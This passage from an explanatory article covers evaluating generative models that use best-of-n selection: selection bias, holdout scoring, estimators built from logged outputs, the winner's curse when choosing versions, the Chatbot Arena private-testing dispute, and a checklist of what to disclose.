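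Comparing two conditions directly takes about a quarter as many judgments in total as comparing each with a reference, because the reference adds noise. A direct comparison also checks the Bradley–Terry assumption that the judges' preferences fit on one scale. In this example, the tuned generator should win about 52% of direct comparisons when both generators use selection. A result well below 50% would mean that the assumption doesn't hold.

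### What each claim needs

Few studies have the resources to test every condition at every n, and many don't need to. The three views of what judges should see support different claims, and each claim requires its own minimum set of conditions.

| Claim | Conditions to judge | Other information readers need |
|---|---|---|
| The system gives users better outputs than a rival | The system and its rival, each as users would receive it | n, the selector, the cost per output, and whether users really get the selection |
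| Training improved what the generator typically produces | Base and tuned, single draws | Sampling settings and how the developers chose them for each generator |
| Training improved the generator for people who use selection | Base and tuned, best-of-n, at the values of n those people use | The selector and its role in training |
| Training helps less, or more, once selection is in place | All four | The scale, and a margin of error for the interaction |

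A developer who only wants to sell the system can leave the base generator out of the comparison. This becomes a problem when the developer credits the training method in the announcement.

### Many values of n from one pool

Generating and judging new outputs for every n would take a lot of work, so the WebGPT researchers reused one pool of answers for every n up to the size of the pool. As in the earlier method for judging a whole pool, they weighted each answer's rating by the share of possible groups of n answers in which the selecting scorer ranks that answer first.

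Suppose a pool holds four answers. From the lowest scorer ranking to the highest, their ratings are 2, 5, 7 and 4.

| n | Weights, from lowest-ranked to highest | Expected rating |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 | 4.50 |
| 2 | 0, 1/6, 2/6, 3/6 | 5.17 |
| 3 | 0, 0, 1/4, 3/4 | 4.75 |
| 4 | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 4.00 |

Four ratings are enough to show quality rising and then falling. The estimate is unbiased if the answers are independent draws and the scorer's ranking doesn't change. It is less reliable near the top of the range, since at n = 4 it depends on a single answer, and it can't be extended to n = 5.

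The WebGPT researchers took their ratings from a second reward model trained on a separate part of the data. Its predictions closely matched human preferences up to n = 64. They expected its ratings to be too high at much larger n, because strong enough selection would eventually exploit the second model's errors too.

### Scores that select and scores that evaluate

A language model used as a judge may give the same answer a different score each time. If a developer scores each candidate several times, keeps the one with the highest average and reports that average, the reported score will be too high, because the winner probably had lucky scores. With 16 equally good candidates and four scores each, the inflation averages about 0.88 standard deviations of a single score.

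Shah and Li (2026), in *Holdout Best-of-N*, never evaluate a candidate on a score that helped to select it. With three scores per candidate, the method works like this:

1. Pick the candidate with the best average on scores 1 and 2, and record its score 3.
2. Pick again using scores 2 and 3, and record the winner's score 1.
3. Pick again using scores 3 and 1, and record the winner's score 2.
4. Average the three recorded scores.

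The result is an unbiased estimate for a system that selects on two scores, not three. Shah and Li prove that, without further assumptions about the scores, an unbiased estimate exists only if the system selects on fewer scores per candidate than the developer has collected. To evaluate selection on all three, the developer can score the winner once more.

Averaging more scores per candidate doesn't always improve selection. Suppose two candidates have true ratings of 0 and 0.5, and each score is off by +1 or −1 with equal probability. Selection picks the worse candidate 25% of the time with one score per candidate, and 31% of the time with the average of two. An estimate of how well selection works with a given number of scores is therefore not a safe lower bound for how well it works with more.

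Removing the bias also makes the estimate noisier. For two equally good candidates with 100 normally distributed scores each, the method's mean squared error is about 3.2 times that of reporting the winner's average. The increase in error is much smaller if the system selects on a few scores and the developer evaluates on the rest.

The proof assumes that repeated scores are independent and that their distribution doesn't change between calls. Shah and Li tested the method only on synthetic scores. The method doesn't help with a reward model that always gives the same output the same score, because there is no random variation to remove.

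### Estimates from logged outputs

A company may have only a log with one output per prompt and one outcome per output, such as a user's rating. *Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment* (Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimates from such a log how well best-of-n would have performed.

Each logged output gets a weight of n × Fⁿ⁻¹, the factor from the best-of-n formula given earlier, where F is the share of the generator's outputs that score lower. For n = 4, an output at the 90th percentile gets a weight of about 2.9, and one at the median gets 0.5. To estimate F, the company samples more outputs for the same prompt and scores them. It doesn't need the generator's probabilities, which commercial interfaces often don't provide.

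The estimator combines these weights with a model of the outcomes:

1. Fit a model that predicts the outcome from the prompt and the output.
2. Draw a pool of new outputs for each logged prompt and calculate the predicted outcome of the best-of-n pick.
3. Find the model's error on each logged output, multiply it by that output's weight, and add the average to the estimate.

The last step corrects for the model's prediction errors, so the confidence intervals remain valid in large samples even if those errors are systematic. The method assumes that the logged outputs came from the same generator as the new ones, that the prompts are independent and represent future use, and that no two different outputs have the same score.

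Large n is also a problem here, because a few high-scoring outputs in the log receive most of the weight. At n = 64, 1,000 logged outputs would give an effective sample size of only about 31 if the estimate relied on the weights alone. A good outcome model reduces this loss of precision.

Schweisthal and colleagues also use the estimates to choose n. Their cautious rule calculates a lower confidence bound on the improvement over a single draw for each candidate n and picks the n with the highest bound. If no bound is above zero, it keeps single draws. The selecting scorer's own scores aren't enough to choose n, because they can keep rising after quality peaks, as they did in the paper's mathematics tests.

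This method needs one trusted rating per prompt, whereas HedgeTune, described earlier, needs one for every candidate, so the full design could require far fewer ratings. If judges compared one random output per prompt with the reference model's output, the same calculation would estimate the win rate of best-of-n, though only roughly at large n.

None of the three estimators turns a scorer's rating into a human preference. If a judge model adds a point to every long answer, neither averaging 100 scores nor holding some out removes that point. A developer who reports an unbiased estimate should say whose ratings it estimates.

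### Luck in choosing a version

The tuned generator in a comparison is often the best of several versions, while there is usually only one base generator. If the developers use the same judgments to choose the version and to report its result, luck inflates the tuned result but not the base result. In the example with 400 comparisons per condition, choosing the best of five equally good versions would inflate the win rate by about 2.9 points on average, more than a third of the tuned generator's 8-point lead.

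*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* measures this winner's curse in a simulation. Every candidate has the same true score, about 60% on a test of 500 questions. One team reports the best score among 3 to 50 candidates, and a rival team reports the best among three.

| Candidates tried | Inflation of the best score | Chance of outscoring the rival |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 points | 48.3% |
| 5 | 2.3 points | 62.1% |
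| 10 | 3.1 points | 76.4% |
| 20 | 3.7 points | 86.3% |
| 50 | 4.0 points | 94.0% |

The inflation grows slowly, but the chance of a false win grows quickly because the teams have no real difference to outweigh the luck. *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* (de la Pena, Lin and de la Peña, 2026) proves that having no real difference is the worst case, since real differences between candidates can only reduce the pure selection bias. For equally good candidates with normally distributed scores, quadrupling the number of test questions halves the inflation.

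*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* proposes a protocol called SIREN as a remedy. The developers stop searching, freeze a shortlist of candidates and take a new set of questions. They repeatedly split the questions in two, use one part to weight the candidates and the other to score the weighted mixture, and average the results. In the simulation, this kept the average error within about 0.4 points. But the weights favour good candidates without settling on one, so the estimate is for a mixture of the shortlist, not the single version a company would normally release.

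Holding out questions matters more when developers reuse a small test many times. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) had language models rewrite their own instructions over many rounds and keep any rewrite that scored better. The final score exceeded accuracy on held-out questions by 13 to 20 points with 16 test questions, and by 1 to 5 points with 256. After the first round, only 4% to 39% of the rewrites were real improvements.

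Hu and Tang recommend scoring the starting and final versions on questions that nobody used for selection. Doing this with 64 questions removed the average bias, but individual estimates were still off by about 6 points, so the test has to be large as well as new. Likewise, when people judge the outputs, the developers should collect new judgments on new prompts after choosing a version.

### The dispute over private testing

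Singh and colleagues counted 27 private variants that Meta tested on Chatbot Arena shortly before it released Llama 4 in 2025. They also tried to estimate how much such testing raises a model's score. They report a simulated gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one passage of their paper, and about 50 points from 20 variants in another.

The leaderboard's operators rejected those figures. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* puts the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and says it shrinks towards zero as new votes arrive. LMArena also objects that the size of the simulated gain depends on how different the researchers chose to make the variants. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note on the simulation, makes the same objection.

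The estimates seem to measure different things. The technical note simulated identical submissions, so its small effect comes from luck alone. A rough calculation supports that result, since a rating based on 3,000 votes has a standard error of about 6 points and the best of 50 identical variants should gain about 14. If the variants differ in strength, testing also helps a company find a better one. That part of the gain is real as long as the company releases the variant it tested, though a rival that could test only one might still call the contest unfair.

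Singh and colleagues also submitted two identical copies of a model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. LMArena replied that the confidence intervals overlap. Both points are sound. Each score had a margin of error of about 21 points, so a difference of 17 is unremarkable, but a company that published only the higher score would keep the benefit of the luck. (Neither side was disinterested. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which enters models on the leaderboard, and LMArena was defending its own product.)

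After the dispute, LMArena said that if a company had tested more than ten models in parallel, the released model's score would be marked as provisional until the model had 2,000 fresh votes. By April 2026, Arena had extended this to every released model that was first tested anonymously, but it no longer specified in its policy how many fresh votes are enough. If the old votes stay in the rating, fresh votes reduce the inflation from lucky early votes but don't remove it. With 3,000 old votes and 2,000 new ones, about 60% of the inflation would remain.

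Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every variant's score permanently and to limit each company to a small number of private variants, such as three at a time. Arena still lets companies withdraw unreleased variants and receive the results privately, so readers can't tell how many variants a company tested to get its ranking.

### What published guidance covers

Guidance on human evaluation mostly concerns the judges. *Toward Verifiable and Reproducible Human Evaluation for Text-to-Image Generation* (Otani, Togashi and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 37 papers on image generators and found that 20 used human judges. Of these, 18 reported the number of samples, 11 the number of judges and four the number of ratings per sample. None reported how well the judges agreed.

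The survey's table of reporting details has no entry for how researchers chose the images, although the 37 papers it covers include those on Parti and GLIDE, where reranking affected the comparisons. Otani and colleagues stated in one sentence that they had not screened the images in their own test of four generators.

One set of experiments shows why details about the judges matter. Different groups of online workers rated the same kinds of images for realism on a five-point scale. Workers selected only for experience rated real photographs 0.97 points higher than images from Stable Diffusion. Workers with the platform's "Masters" qualification rated them 1.93 points higher and agreed with one another much more. The measured gap between a base and a tuned generator could also depend on which workers the developers hire.

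Otani and colleagues recommend rating each image separately instead of comparing pairs, because a win over a weak baseline provides little information and baselines soon go out of date. Separate ratings would also put all four conditions on one scale without a reference model. People are less consistent when they rate images one at a time, but in a pilot, more specific answer labels raised agreement on realism from 0.18 to 0.39, where 1 is perfect agreement.

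The survey paper gives two figures for how many prompts a stable ranking needs, more than 100 in one place and more than 500 in another. The four generators it tested differed widely, but a base generator and its tuned version are usually much closer, so even 500 prompts may be too few to compare them.

*SCOOTER* (2025), a protocol for judging images designed to fool classifiers, criticizes the earlier protocol for giving inexperienced researchers too little help with screening participants and analysing results. It also notes the lack of attention checks, which catch people who click without looking. Its aims include clear rules on pay, neutral task descriptions and step-by-step statistics. These would make judgments more reliable, but they would not show how much of a best-of-64 image's quality came from training and how much from selection.

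The work on the winner's curse instead covers how many versions developers tried and whether they tested the winner on fresh data, but it usually treats the final system as a single unit. Researchers could follow both kinds of guidance and still compare selected outputs from a tuned generator with single samples from its base model.

### A disclosure list

A paper or announcement that credits training with an improvement should state:

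- which of the four conditions the judges saw, and how the developers chose the outputs of every rival system;
- the value of n for each system, with results at other values if the claim extends to them;
- the selector, the data behind it, and any part it played in training, choosing settings or evaluation;
- the sampling settings, and how much the developers searched for good ones for each system;
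- where the prompts came from, and whether anyone had used them for training or for choosing a version;
- how many versions the developers tried, and whether the reported result comes from judgments made after the choice;
- who the judges were, what instructions they had, whether they were blind to the condition, and how often they agreed;
- the number of wins, losses and ties, with a margin of error that treats prompts, not individual votes, as the independent units;
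- the cost of each delivered output, and whether users will receive the same selection.
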